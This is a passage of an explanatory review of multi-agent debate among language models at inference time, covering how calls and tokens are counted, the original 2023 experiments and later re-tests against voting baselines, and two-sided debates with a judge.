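# Multi-agent debate at inference time: debaters, judges, call budgets and fair comparisons

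## What a multi-agent debate is and how its cost is counted

Multi-agent debate is a way to get better answers from large language models without training them further. Several instances of a model answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and write revised ones. After one or more exchanges, a vote or another model turns the revised answers into a single result. The debate happens at inference time, when a trained model responds to a prompt, so it needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers have applied the method to school mathematics, general-knowledge exams, medical questions, phishing emails and legal arguments. Even three agents and a single exchange can use about ten times the text of one ordinary answer, and simpler methods that use the same amount of computing also raise accuracy. Much of the research is therefore about whether the exchange of messages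 itself improves the answers.

The term "debate" covers two lines of work with different purposes. The older one proposes debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described a game in which two agents state their answers and then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. They meant the game for training, and an agent trained on it could later answer without debating. Work on this kind of debate continues, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares people with weaker models as judges. The second line, debate among peers, aims at higher accuracy. It began with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* by Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in which the agents are copies of one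 model and neither compete nor try to persuade a judge.

### Calls, agents, rounds and messages

The basic unit is the model call, in which a model reads one prompt and writes one response. Both consist of tokens, which are words or word fragments. An agent is one model instance taking part in a debate. Several agents may be copies of the same model, in which case they differ only in their instructions, what they have read, and the randomness in their word choice. That is often enough to produce different answers to the same question. A mixed team is one whose agents run on different models. Some debates have a judge, a model or person who reads the exchange and decides the answer. Agents who argue for an answer before a judge are called debaters.

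A round is one pass in which every agent writes once. In round 1 the agents answer independently, and from round 2 on they can read earlier answers. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses "debate round" only for the passes after the first, and some papers start counting at round 0, so "two rounds" can mean two calls per agent or three. Many designs stop as soon as all the agents agree. Because the agents may never agree, these designs also set a round cap, or maximum number of rounds. The cap determines the maximum number of calls, and questions on which the agents agree early use fewer.

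Designers must also decide which agents read whose messages. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) represents this as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that reads its messages. In a fully connected team, every agent reads all the others, while in a ring, each reads one neighbour. Agents can write simultaneously, seeing only earlier rounds, or they can take turns. If they take turns, even their first-round answers are not independent, and an early mistake can sway the agents who follow. Agents may receive messages word for word or as summaries.

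Aggregation turns the agents' answers into one. The simplest rule is a majority vote, which needs no extra model call. Pham and colleagues point out that voting does not suit debates between two agents, where any disagreement is a tie, or open-ended tasks such as summarization, where several different answers can all be good. They instead took the answer of the agent with the lowest temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Other designs have a judge decide, or have a model write a synthesis of the answers.

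To distinguish debate from similar techniques, Motger and colleagues require at least two AI agents that work on the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes a single agent reflecting on its own answer, as well as a team whose members each do a different part of a job and pass the results along.

### One question, from prompt to final answer

Du and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two agents, three rounds and a word problem. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The agents have to find the total number of gems, which is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595.

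In round 1 each agent sees only the problem. Agent 1 treats the number of rubies as an unknown, although the problem determines it, and reaches 225 by trial and error. Agent 2 works out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and answers 595. The program running the debate then copies each agent's answer into the other's second prompt and asks for an updated response, "using the solutions from other agents as additional information".

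In round 2, agent 1 accepts that there are 140 rubies but counts 245 emeralds instead of 280, so it answers 560. Agent 2 stays at 595. The program swaps the answers again, and in round 3 agent 1 also gives 595. The agents agree, so aggregation is trivial.

The run took six calls. A vote after either of the first two rounds would have been a tie, so in this case the third round changed the outcome. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that agents will move toward the correct answer. Agent 2 could have gone along with a wrong one, and Du and colleagues report debates in which all the agents settled on an incorrect answer and confidently affirmed it.

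### The methods that debate has to beat

The weakest baseline is a single pass, meaning one answer from one model call. A debate may beat it only because it uses more calls.

Self-consistency, which samples several independent answers from one model and takes the most common, is harder to beat. A debate among five copies of a model already contains a five-sample self-consistency run, because the agents answer independently in round 1. An experimenter who saves those answers can vote on them and get this comparison without further calls. In self-correction, one agent rereads and revises its own answer without seeing anyone else's, so comparing it with debate helps separate the benefit of a second look from the benefit of other agents' answers. Many current models also generate thinking tokens, a stretch of reasoning before the final answer, and a user can use extra computation for longer thinking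 instead of more agents.

Mixture-of-agents is closer to debate. A first layer of models answers the question, each model in the next layer reads those answers and writes a new one, and a last model combines the results. Text passes only from each layer to the next. The usual baseline for debate before a judge is consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for one answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sorts inference methods by what each call reads. In "more samples", every call reads only the question, and a fixed rule such as a vote combines the answers. In "more thinking", a single chain continues from its own earlier output. In "more agents", at least one call reads text from another chain. This last class includes debate and mixture-of-agents, but also a model that picks the best of several independent samples, even though the agents that wrote them never read each other's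 work. A vote among different models still counts as "more samples". A gain for debate with a judge over a plain vote is therefore weak evidence that discussion helps, since the judge alone might have produced it. To test for this, the experimenter would also have to give the judge the undebated answers.

### Counting calls and tokens

K agents debating for T rounds make K × T calls. A judge that responds once at the end adds one call, and a judge that responds after every round adds T. A method's call budget is the number of calls it may use on one question.

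Calls are easy to count, but the count understates how much computation a debate uses, because an agent reads much more in round 2 than in round 1. The token budget, the amount of text a method may read and write on one question, includes this extra reading. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expresses a debate's token use as the number of independent samples that would use the same amount of text.

The derivation is short. Suppose the prompt has *c* tokens and an answer has *ℓ* tokens, so that one independent sample costs *c* + *ℓ*. Every call in the debate reads the prompt and writes an answer, which comes to KT(*c* + *ℓ*) tokens. On top of that, in each of the T − 1 rounds after the first, each of the K agents reads the latest answers of its K − 1 peers, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)*ℓ* tokens. Dividing the sum by the cost of one sample gives

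samples = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = *ℓ* / (*c* + *ℓ*).

Here r is the fraction of one sample's tokens that belong to the answer. It is close to 0 for a long document with a one-line answer and close to 1 for a short question with a long worked solution.

If a prompt has 200 tokens and each answer has 300, one sample uses 500 tokens and r is 0.6. With three agents and two rounds, the first round uses 3 × 500 = 1,500 tokens. In the second round, each agent reads the prompt and the other two agents' answers and writes a new one, which uses 200 + 600 + 300 = 1,100 tokens, or 3,300 for all three. The total of 4,800 tokens equals 9.6 samples, which matches the formula's 6 + 6 × 0.6. With five agents and three rounds, the formula gives 15 + 40 × 0.6 = 39 samples.

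A judge that reads the question and the K final answers, then writes a verdict as long as an answer, adds 1 + Kr samples to the total. This adds 2.8 samples to the smaller debate, for a total of 12.4, and 4 to the larger. If the judge reads every round instead of only the last, it adds 1 + KTr samples, or 10 for five agents and three rounds.

The formula assumes that agents see only their peers' most recent messages, but some designs make them reread all earlier messages. In the algorithm of Pham and colleagues, each new round's prompt contains every answer from all earlier rounds, including the agent's own. The total is then KT + ½K²T(T − 1)r samples, which grows with the square of the number of rounds. For three agents and two rounds the difference is small, with 11.4 samples when agents reread everything and 9.6 when they see only the latest messages. For five agents, the totals are 60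 and 39 after three rounds, and 175 and 73 after five.

The following table uses the same prompt and answer lengths for the baselines. For mixture-of-agents, it assumes that each model after the first layer receives all five answers from the previous layer.

| Method | Calls | Tokens | Equivalent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 500 | 1 |
| Self-correction, one revision | 2 | 1,300 | 2.6 |
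| Self-consistency, 15 samples | 15 | 7,500 | 15 |
| Mixture-of-agents, layers of 5, 5 and 1 | 11 | 14,500 | 29 |
| Debate, 3 agents, 2 rounds | 6 | 4,800 | 9.6 |
| Debate, 5 agents, 3 rounds | 15 | 19,500 | 39 |
| Debate, 5 agents, 3 rounds, judge reads final answers | 16 | 21,500 | 43 |
| Debate, 5 agents, 3 rounds, full history reread | 15 | 30,000 | 60 |

A matched comparison gives debate and its baseline the same amount of a named resource, and the choice of resource can matter a great deal. Against a debate of five agents and three rounds, self-consistency gets 15 samples if the experimenter matches calls and 39 if they match tokens. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a reader needs to know which one a paper made. The formula counts tokens read and written equally, whereas providers commonly charge different prices for them, and less again for text that a server has cached. Token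 counts also don't determine waiting time, since the agents in a round can work in parallel. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tracks six such resources.

The value of r depends on the task, so measuring it is better than assuming it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, debate for three rounds on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The debates used an average of 19,571 tokens per question, 22.4 times the 874 used by a single sample. The formula gives that ratio when r is just under 0.19, well below the 0.6 in the example above.

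Models that think at length before answering lower the ratio further, provided that the agents share only their final answers. If every call in the example used 2,000 additional thinking tokens, one sample would use 2,500 tokens, of which peers would read only 300. r would fall to 0.12, and the debate of five agents and three rounds would equal 19.8 samples, not many more than its 15 calls. Counting calls and counting tokens therefore lead to similar baselines for such models, although the debate would now use 49,500 tokens on one question.

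### What designers usually choose

The costs above depend on design choices, which Motger and colleagues tallied across 141 studies containing 151 distinct debate designs. Their searches ended in July 2025, so the figures cover the first two and a half years of the field. Some designs count under more than one heading because they were tried in several variants.

Most designs (81.5%) include debates in which all the agents run on the same model, and 27.8% include debates that mix models. Different personas are more common than different models, with 53.6% of designs giving them to at least two participants, such as a critic or a medical specialist. Who reads whom stays fixed throughout the debate in 88.7% of designs. In 72.2%, every agent reads every other agent, a figure that counts all two-agent debates as fully connected. Agents write simultaneously in 47.0% of designs and take turns in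 42.4%.

The designs differ even less in how they handle memory. In 94.7% of them, agents can draw on the current debate but keep nothing from earlier ones. Most (86.1%) pass messages on word for word, while 10.6% summarize them.

The agents make the final decision collectively in 52.3% of the designs, and a judge makes it in 39.1%. Another 4.0% combine the two, usually by calling in a judge when the agents fail to agree. Designs for mathematics and other tasks with one right answer tend to use votes, while those for tasks such as evaluating a text tend to use judges. Only 97 of the designs state the exact decision rule. Of these, 46.4% take a majority vote, 20.6% continue until the agents are unanimous, usually with a limit on the number of rounds, and 13.4% have a judge weigh the arguments. The rest score the answers, weight the votes or average numbers.

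Motger and colleagues conclude that this standard pattern rests more on convention than on systematic comparison. It also uses many tokens, because every agent reads every peer's answer in full, which produces the factor K(K − 1) in the token formula. If the five agents in the earlier example stood in a ring and each read only one neighbour's answer, three rounds would use the equivalent of 21 samples instead of 39. If another model condensed the five answers into one shared summary of 300 tokens before each new round, the debate would use the equivalent of 29 samples, even though the number of calls would rise from 15 to 17. The few studies in the review that tried sparser connections or summaries found that accuracy could hold up, though a summary can lose important details. The review also found that studies rarely report accuracy together with tokens or waiting time, so readers have to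 work out the compute used from the numbers of agents and rounds.

Some commercial products also use something like debate. According to *Multi Agent*, SpaceXSI's documentation for a version of its Grok model, 4 or 16 agents "discuss and collaborate" on a query before a leader agent writes the answer, and the customer pays for every agent's tokens. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which coding agents message one another and can challenge one another's findings. OpenAI's multi-agent mode is mainly a division of labour, in which a root agent hands separate tasks to subagents and combines their work.

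## Three copies of one model revise after reading each other

The treasure-chest problem comes from the experiments that started research on debate among peers. Du and colleagues ran most of them on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, with three agents and two rounds. In their released code, the independent first answers count as a round, so each question takes six calls. The 2023 scores don't carry over to current models, but later researchers have reused the prompts and the setting, and they still disagree about what the exchange between agents adds.

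### What each agent reads

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, each agent first gets a prompt to solve the problem, explain its reasoning and end with a single number. In round 2, each agent gets the problem again with the full solutions of the other two agents. Its own first solution is still in its conversation history, so it reads three solutions.

The agents need to see each other's reasoning as well as their answers. When Du and colleagues had the agents share only their final answers, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 81.6% on GSM8K and from 71.1% to 63.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A single agent scored 63.9% on MMLU, so sharing only answers gave no improvement there.

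Small changes in wording affect how quickly the agents agree. After three rounds on GSM8K, 96.1% of agents agreed when prompted for an update "based off the opinion of other agents", compared with 92.3% when prompted to use those opinions "as additional advice". The debates that reached agreement more slowly ended with better answers. Du and colleagues found the agents generally rather "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause.

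After the last round, the program takes the most common answer. If all three agents disagree, the released code keeps the first agent's.

### The 2023 scores and their baselines

The experiments covered six tasks. Two were the GSM8K and MMLU benchmarks. In the other four, the agents evaluated arithmetic expressions with six numbers, chose the next move in chess games between grandmasters, named a legal destination for a chess piece, and wrote short biographies of computer scientists. The chess engine Stockfish scored the chosen moves. ChatGPT checked whether each biography was consistent with a list of reference facts. People reviewed 100 of its judgements and found 93 correct.

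Du and colleagues ran three baselines: a single answer, self-correction with one revision, and a majority vote over six independent answers. The vote therefore used as many model calls as the debate.

| Task | Single answer | Self-correction | Vote of six | Debate, 3 agents, 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (%) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU (%) | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
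| Legal chess moves (%) | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |
| Biographies (%) | 66.0 | 68.3 | no vote possible | 73.8 |
| Best chess move (Stockfish score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 105.2 | 122.9 |

Debate scored highest on every test, but most of these tests used only 100 questions. On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by four questions, and each score had a standard error of close to four points. On two further sets of GSM8K questions, it led by five and eight points. Over all three sets, debate averaged 83.3% and the vote 77.7%, which is better evidence than any one set. With GPT-4, debate also beat the vote, by 56% to 45%, on MATH, a set of competition problems that was among the harder benchmarks in 2023.

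Another comparison is a more direct test of whether the agents need to read each other's answers. Du and colleagues had several agents review their own answers without seeing the others', then took a vote. This scored 80.0% on GSM8K and 65.0% on MMLU, no better than the plain vote.

Debate and voting differ more in tokens than in number of calls. On GSM8K, a single answer took 112 generated tokens on average, the vote 660 and the debate 524. The debate generated fewer tokens than the vote because the revised answers were shorter, but these counts omit what the agents read. The voters read only the problem, while in round 2 the three debating agents each read three solutions of about 112 tokens on top of their prompts, or roughly 1,000 extra tokens in total.

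When choosing the best chess move, the debate generated four times as many tokens as the vote. A single agent replied with little more than the move, about 8 tokens, whereas each second-round agent wrote around 58. Part of the debate's gain may come from writing out any reasoning at all.

Accuracy on arithmetic rose with more agents and more rounds, although Du and colleagues found that extra rounds made little difference after the fourth. Neither test held the number of calls fixed, and each added agent also added a vote. In the largest test, which comes closer to a fair comparison, ten agents debating for two rounds (20 calls) scored 89% on GSM8K and 71% on MMLU, while a vote over 50 independent answers scored 85% and 67%. Debate scored higher with fewer than half the calls. But if the agents read one another's answers in full, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 + 90r samples by the formula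 in the previous section, where r is the answer's share of a sample's tokens. That is more than 50 samples when r exceeds a third.

Du and colleagues also found debates in which every agent began with a wrong answer and ended with the right one. A vote over the same first answers could not have produced the right answer. This doesn't show that debate is the better use of six calls, since three fresh samples might also have produced it.

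### The same prompts on the whole test set

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same prompts and the same version of GPT-3.5, but on all 1,319 test questions. The three agents exchanged answers twice, for a total of three rounds and nine calls per question.

| Answers generated per question | Self-consistency (%) | Debate (%) |
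|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 (single answer) | |
| 3 | 82.5 | |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

Voting on three independent answers, which the debate already has after round 1, raised accuracy by 5.8 points. The first exchange added only 0.7 points, and the second lowered accuracy by 0.2. Self-consistency, which used the same calls to draw new samples, added 2.8 points and then another 2.9. With six answers, its lead over debate is about one and a half standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, so it could be chance. With nine answers, the lead is 5.2 points, or nearly 70 questions, which chance doesn't explain well.

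Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is another way of finding the answer that several attempts agree on, with the model doing the counting. Their other experiments support this. They asked GPT-3.5 to criticize its own answer and then answer again, without showing it any other attempt. After two such revisions, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Since revising alone didn't help, debate's gain more likely comes from having several attempts.

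The two teams' results differ more for voting than for debate. The six-call debate scored 85.0% on 100 questions and 83.2% on 1,319, which are easily compatible. The vote of six averaged 77.7% over the three question sets in the original work but reached 85.3% in the re-test. Huang and colleagues describe the original vote as having only three answers, which would account for part of the gap. However, the 2024 version by Du and colleagues says there were six, and the 660 generated tokens fit six answers of 112 tokens. The cause of the discrepancy is still unclear.

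The re-test also covered just one model and one kind of problem. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* that the re-test didn't look for the best combination of agents and rounds, and that grade-school mathematics is a narrow test of reasoning.

### Twenty-three models against nine samples

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) widened the comparison to 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. They chose mostly small models because the largest ones make too few mistakes on these benchmarks for debate to correct. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, using prompts based on those from 2023. The control was a majority vote over nine independent samples from the same model, with the same spread of temperatures. They tested every method on the same 100 questions per task.

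| Task | One agent (%) | Debate, 3 agents, 3 rounds (%) | Vote of nine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate scored 3.3 points higher than a single agent on GSM8K, 6.6 higher on MMLU and 5.7 higher on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Most models were already close to perfect on arithmetic. When debate was compared with a vote over nine samples, the differences on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU were too small to distinguish from zero, and debate scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA.

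The gains over one agent were also uneven. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B improved by 32 points and Mistral 7B by 12, which together is more than half of the total gain across the 23 models. The median model gained one point. The baseline is a little unusual because the single agent was asked to double-check its answer, which is a form of self-correction. Llama 3.2 3B scored 17% on MMLU in this condition, below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement in debate is probably recovery from a bad baseline.

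Debate generated 1.06 times as much text as the vote. It used 3.4 times as many input and output tokens together, because the agents reread a growing transcript in every round, and it took 1.6 times as long to run. Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of generated answers, which favours debate more than matching total tokens would. With equal total tokens, the vote could have had about 31 samples instead of nine.

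The growing transcript also caused a measurement problem. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and five of the models reasoned at such length that they had no room left for an answer in later rounds. The scoring program counted these blanks as errors. In the original runs, debate scored 1.84 points lower than votes of the same size across teams of three, five and seven agents. Ferreira and colleagues repeated the affected runs with a larger window, and the gap fell to 0.06 points.

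An error in the other direction briefly made debate look better on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The software had limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 thinking tokens instead of 40,960. Independent samples often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, while agents in later rounds could start from their peers' conclusions. Debate led by 3.2 points under this limit, but the lead wasn't statistically significant. With the limit corrected, debate scored 54.3%, the vote 54.9% and a single agent 49.1%.

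A majority vote doesn't work for biographies, so Ferreira and colleagues pooled the claims from nine independent drafts. Of the checkable claims, 64.6% were correct, compared with 55.6% for the three drafts from a debate. This is a poor result for debate, but the control doesn't produce a usable biography, because someone would still have to choose a draft or combine them.

### When the repairs happen

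Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds for ten teams of three different models each. A vote on the first answers scored 84.6% on average over the four tasks. One exchange raised this to 87.2%, and the scores after three, four and five rounds were 87.4%, 87.5% and 87.0%. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy peaked at 81.0% after the first exchange and fell to 78.6% by round 5.

Across the debates, agents changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. When the majority was wrong in round 1, debate overturned it 63.7% of the time in teams of different models and 42.9% of the time among copies of one model.

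These results came mainly from mixed teams, but the second exchange also brought no improvement in the GPT-3.5 re-test. A designer who copies the three-round setting is probably spending calls on a third round that helps very little.

### Personas and different models

If copies of one model make the same mistakes, making the agents less alike should help. Du and colleagues reported gains from two ways of doing this. Telling the agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised their MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2%. In a second experiment, ChatGPT and Google's Bard solved 17 of 20 mathematics problems by debating, compared with 14 for ChatGPT and 11 for Bard on their own. Each gain was only about three questions, and the second experiment had no voting baseline.

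Ferreira and colleagues tested personas much more thoroughly. They wrote 50 unusual ones, including a pirate captain and a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and measured how differently the model represents the personas in a team. Each persona's description produces a vector inside the model. The cosine similarities between these vectors form a matrix *S*, and the team's diversity score is *D* = det(*S*). The determinant is 0 if two personas have identical vectors and 1 if all the vectors are at right angles. For every model, they searched all 19,600 possible trios to find the one with the highest score.

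Even these most diverse trios scored 2.7 points lower on GSM8K and 4.4 lower on CommonsenseQA than debaters without personas. The least diverse trios lost more, 4.3 and 7.3 points, and accuracy stayed level or rose slightly as diversity increased, so diversity doesn't explain the loss. Playing any irrelevant character seems to make a small model less accurate. The loss was smaller for more capable models, so the result doesn't rule out that sensible professional roles could help a larger one.

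Mixing models did no such harm, but debate still scored lower than voting on average. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine samples, three from each model. Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of questions, debate trailed by 0.93 points. Debate did beat voting by 0.44 points in teams made up entirely of strong models. It also won by 2.8 points on MMLU in one arrangement of five agents, where the weakest of four models appeared twice.

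In 19 combinations of team and task, a debating team of different models beat its best member's solo score by at least 10 points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with a vote over the same models. Most of the benefit of a mixed team therefore seems available without discussion, although later experiments look more closely at cases where the majority starts out wrong.

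### How the gain can be real and still disappear

Comparing debate with a single answer measures the combined effect of more attempts, a vote and an exchange. Comparing it with a vote that uses the same number of calls measures only whether the later calls help more as revisions than as new attempts. Debate can beat a single answer without beating that vote. In the GPT-3.5 re-test, the six-call debate beat a single answer by 6.5 points, but a vote on three independent answers would have gained 5.8 of those points.

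The agents do influence one another, even though debate ties with the vote. They correct more answers than they spoil, but adding samples to a small vote also corrects some of its wrong answers, and on these tasks it corrects about as many. Probability theory gives a reason to expect this, which is discussed with the experiment on five voting agents. The narrower 2023 finding that debate beats a vote of six remains in dispute. Neither re-test reproduced it, but Ferreira and colleagues used different models and gave debate three rounds.

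The third round may have put debate at a disadvantage. If copies of a model gain as little from that round as the mixed teams did, a two-round debate with six calls would come close to matching nine samples. By the token formula, it would use the equivalent of 6 + 6r samples, between 6 and 12, so the two methods could cost about the same. Huang and colleagues compared the methods at six calls each, and self-consistency still led by 2.1 points, but that comparison covered only GPT-3.5 on school mathematics.

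## Two opposed debaters, a judge and a rule for stopping

A second design from 2023 gives one agent the job of disagreeing, because debating copies tend to agree too readily. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, put two debaters on opposite sides of a question and had a judge decide after each round whether to continue.

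They meant it as an alternative to self-correction. They argued that once a model is confident in an answer, rereading its own work rarely produces a new idea, even when the answer is wrong, and called this "degeneration of thought".

### The debaters and the judge's two jobs

In the main experiments, both debaters and the judge run on GPT-3.5. The debaters speak in a fixed order, starting with the affirmative debater's answer, and each reads the whole debate so far. The negative debater is told that it disagrees with the affirmative side and is asked for its reasons and its own answer.

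After both debaters have spoken in each round, the judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution and, if so, ends it. If three rounds pass without one, the judge extracts a final answer from the transcript. The judge has no access to the correct answer, so it can stop the debate too early or choose the wrong side.

In one test question, Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down it at 3, and the debaters must find her average speed. The affirmative debater averages the two speeds and answers 2. The negative debater objects that this ignores the distance. In a later turn, it calculates that if the hill is *d* metres long, Alice walks 2*d* metres in *d* + *d*/3 seconds, which gives 1.5 metres per second. The judge sides with the negative debater.

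### Two tasks with tempting wrong answers

Liang and colleagues chose two tasks on which the obvious answer is usually wrong. One was answering 200 arithmetic questions like Alice's, and the other was translating 1,000 ambiguous Chinese sentences into English. In 200 of the Chinese sentences, a word has several meanings. For example, the verb in a sentence about destroying an enemy division literally means "eat up", and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 translated it that way. The debate produced "Eliminate an enemy division". The other 800 sentences have ambiguous grammar, which the reader needs either general knowledge (450 sentences) or the context (350) to resolve. Three professional translators scored the translations from 1 to 5.

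| Method | Ambiguous word | Grammar, general knowledge | Grammar, context | Arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, single answer | 3.14 | 3.43 | 3.57 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5, self-correction | 3.43 | 3.46 | 3.63 | 27.5 |
| GPT-3.5, several samples | 3.16 | 3.46 | 3.58 | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5, debate | 3.78 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4, single answer | 3.41 | 3.63 | 3.65 | 51.0 |

In the "several samples" row, a separate quality model picked the best of four translations, while the arithmetic score comes from self-consistency.

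Debate with GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on all three kinds of sentence, but the lead was large only for sentences with ambiguous words. On the other two kinds, which made up 800 sentences, the leads were 0.04 and 0.02 points on a five-point scale. On arithmetic, debate beat self-consistency by 15 questions out of 200, or about 1.6 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. Liang and colleagues don't say how many samples they used for the self-consistency vote. They also report a temperature of 0 for their experiments. Repeated samples would hardly differ at that setting, so the baseline may have been weak.

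The debates generated 2.46 times as much text as a single worked answer, not counting the text the agents read. Most of the translation debates ended after one round. Adding a third and a fourth debater lowered the average translation score from 3.69 to 3.58 and then to 3.49, apparently because the debaters lost track of one another's views in the longer transcripts.

### How much disagreement to ask for

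Liang and colleagues tried four instructions, ranging from full consensus on every point to disagreement on every point. The mild default told debaters they didn't have to agree fully, because the aim was to find the correct answer. Some disagreement improved the translations. With the strongest instruction, the debaters disagreed 98.8% of the time, but the translations weren't the best. Liang and colleagues suspected that these debaters were trying to win rather than find the answer.

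This setting mattered more than the choice between debate and other methods. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared seven methods on GPT-3.5. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best configuration of the two-sided debate scored 58%, the lowest of the seven. A single agent and self-consistency each reached 60%, the debate of Du and colleagues 64%, and Medprompt, which votes over answers prompted with worked examples, 65%. On average across all the datasets, the two-sided debates ended with worse answers than the first debater's initial ones. The negative debater was contradicting correct answers as well as wrong ones.

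Smit and colleagues then added one sentence to the negative debater's prompt: "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time". On 376 medical questions, changing X improved the two-sided debate by about 15 points. The same sentence improved Du and colleagues' debate by about 5 points and hardly affected a third design, ChatEval. With X at 90, the two-sided debate moved from last place to first on the full MedQA set, ahead of Medprompt. Smit and colleagues describe the 376 tuning questions as a subset of MedQA, so the full set wasn't a fully independent test.

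A debater that agrees 90% of the time offers little opposition, so the result is evidence against forcing disagreement on this kind of question. On the counter-intuitive arithmetic questions, low agreement worked better instead. Contradiction is more useful when the first answer is probably wrong. The format also helped, because Smit and colleagues had turned 50 of these questions into a choice between two answers, which left a debater that rejected the wrong answer with the right one.

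The 90% setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. A designer would therefore have to tune the setting for each model and type of question, using questions with known answers.

Later tests of the two-sided design also conflict, even on the same model. In *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026), two-sided debate with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat a single answer on all six tasks, by 1.5 to 5.3 points. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), it scored below a single answer with the same model on four of five tasks, by 2.8 to 10 points. Those four tasks asked which of two responses was better, and Hu, Tan and colleagues suggest that a two-sided debate gives the wrong response an equal chance to persuade the judge. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B also often did worse in two-sided debates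 than alone.

### Whether the judge favours its own model

Liang and colleagues also counted which debater the judge chose on 200 questions.

| Judge | Affirmative | Negative | Affirmative wins | Negative wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 87 | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 120 | 77 | 3 |

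When the debaters ran on different models, the GPT-4 judge preferred the GPT-4 debater, whichever side it argued. Liang and colleagues read this as bias, and advise using one model for all three roles or a judge unrelated to both debaters. But GPT-4 was also the stronger model, so its debater may have given better answers. Rerunning the mixed debates with GPT-3.5 as judge would have helped separate the two explanations.

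The negative debater won more often when all three agents were the same model, and by a clear margin with GPT-4. Liang and colleagues say this is because it corrects the affirmative side's mistakes. But it also always speaks last, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. A designer can check for an order effect by swapping the speaking order on a sample of questions.

### A capped loop and its worst case

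The following pseudocode puts the two-sided debate into a loop that always ends. The comments mark every model call.

```
debate(question, max_rounds):
    transcript = [question]
    for round = 1 to max_rounds:
        add affirmative(transcript) to transcript     # 1 call
        add negative(transcript) to transcript        # 1 call
        verdict = judge_stop(transcript)              # 1 call
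        if verdict is valid and verdict.finished:
            return verdict.answer
    answer = judge_extract(transcript)                # 1 call, at the cap only
    if answer is valid:
        return answer
    return the affirmative debater's latest answer
```

A debate capped at *R* rounds takes at least 3 calls and at most 3*R* + 1, which is 10 for the three-round cap of Liang and colleagues. A designer can lower the maximum by one call by skipping the stop check in the last round and going straight to extraction.

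The gap is wider in tokens than in calls. Suppose the question has 200 tokens, every message has 300, and the transcript contains only the question and the debaters' messages. A debate that ends after one round uses 2,400 tokens, as many as 4.8 independent samples. A debate that reaches the cap uses 14,900, or 29.8 samples.

Fan and colleagues use a similar loop with a cap of five rounds, which gives 16 calls. Their program repeats the judge's call until the output has the right format, so repeated formatting errors could push the total number of calls past any cap. In the pseudocode above, the debate continues after an invalid verdict.

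### Stopping when the answers settle

The simplest stopping rule is to run a fixed number of rounds, whatever the debaters say. This makes the number of model calls predictable, but it uses as many calls on easy questions as on hard ones. Adding rounds can lower accuracy as well as raise it, so the rule's effect on accuracy depends on the number chosen.

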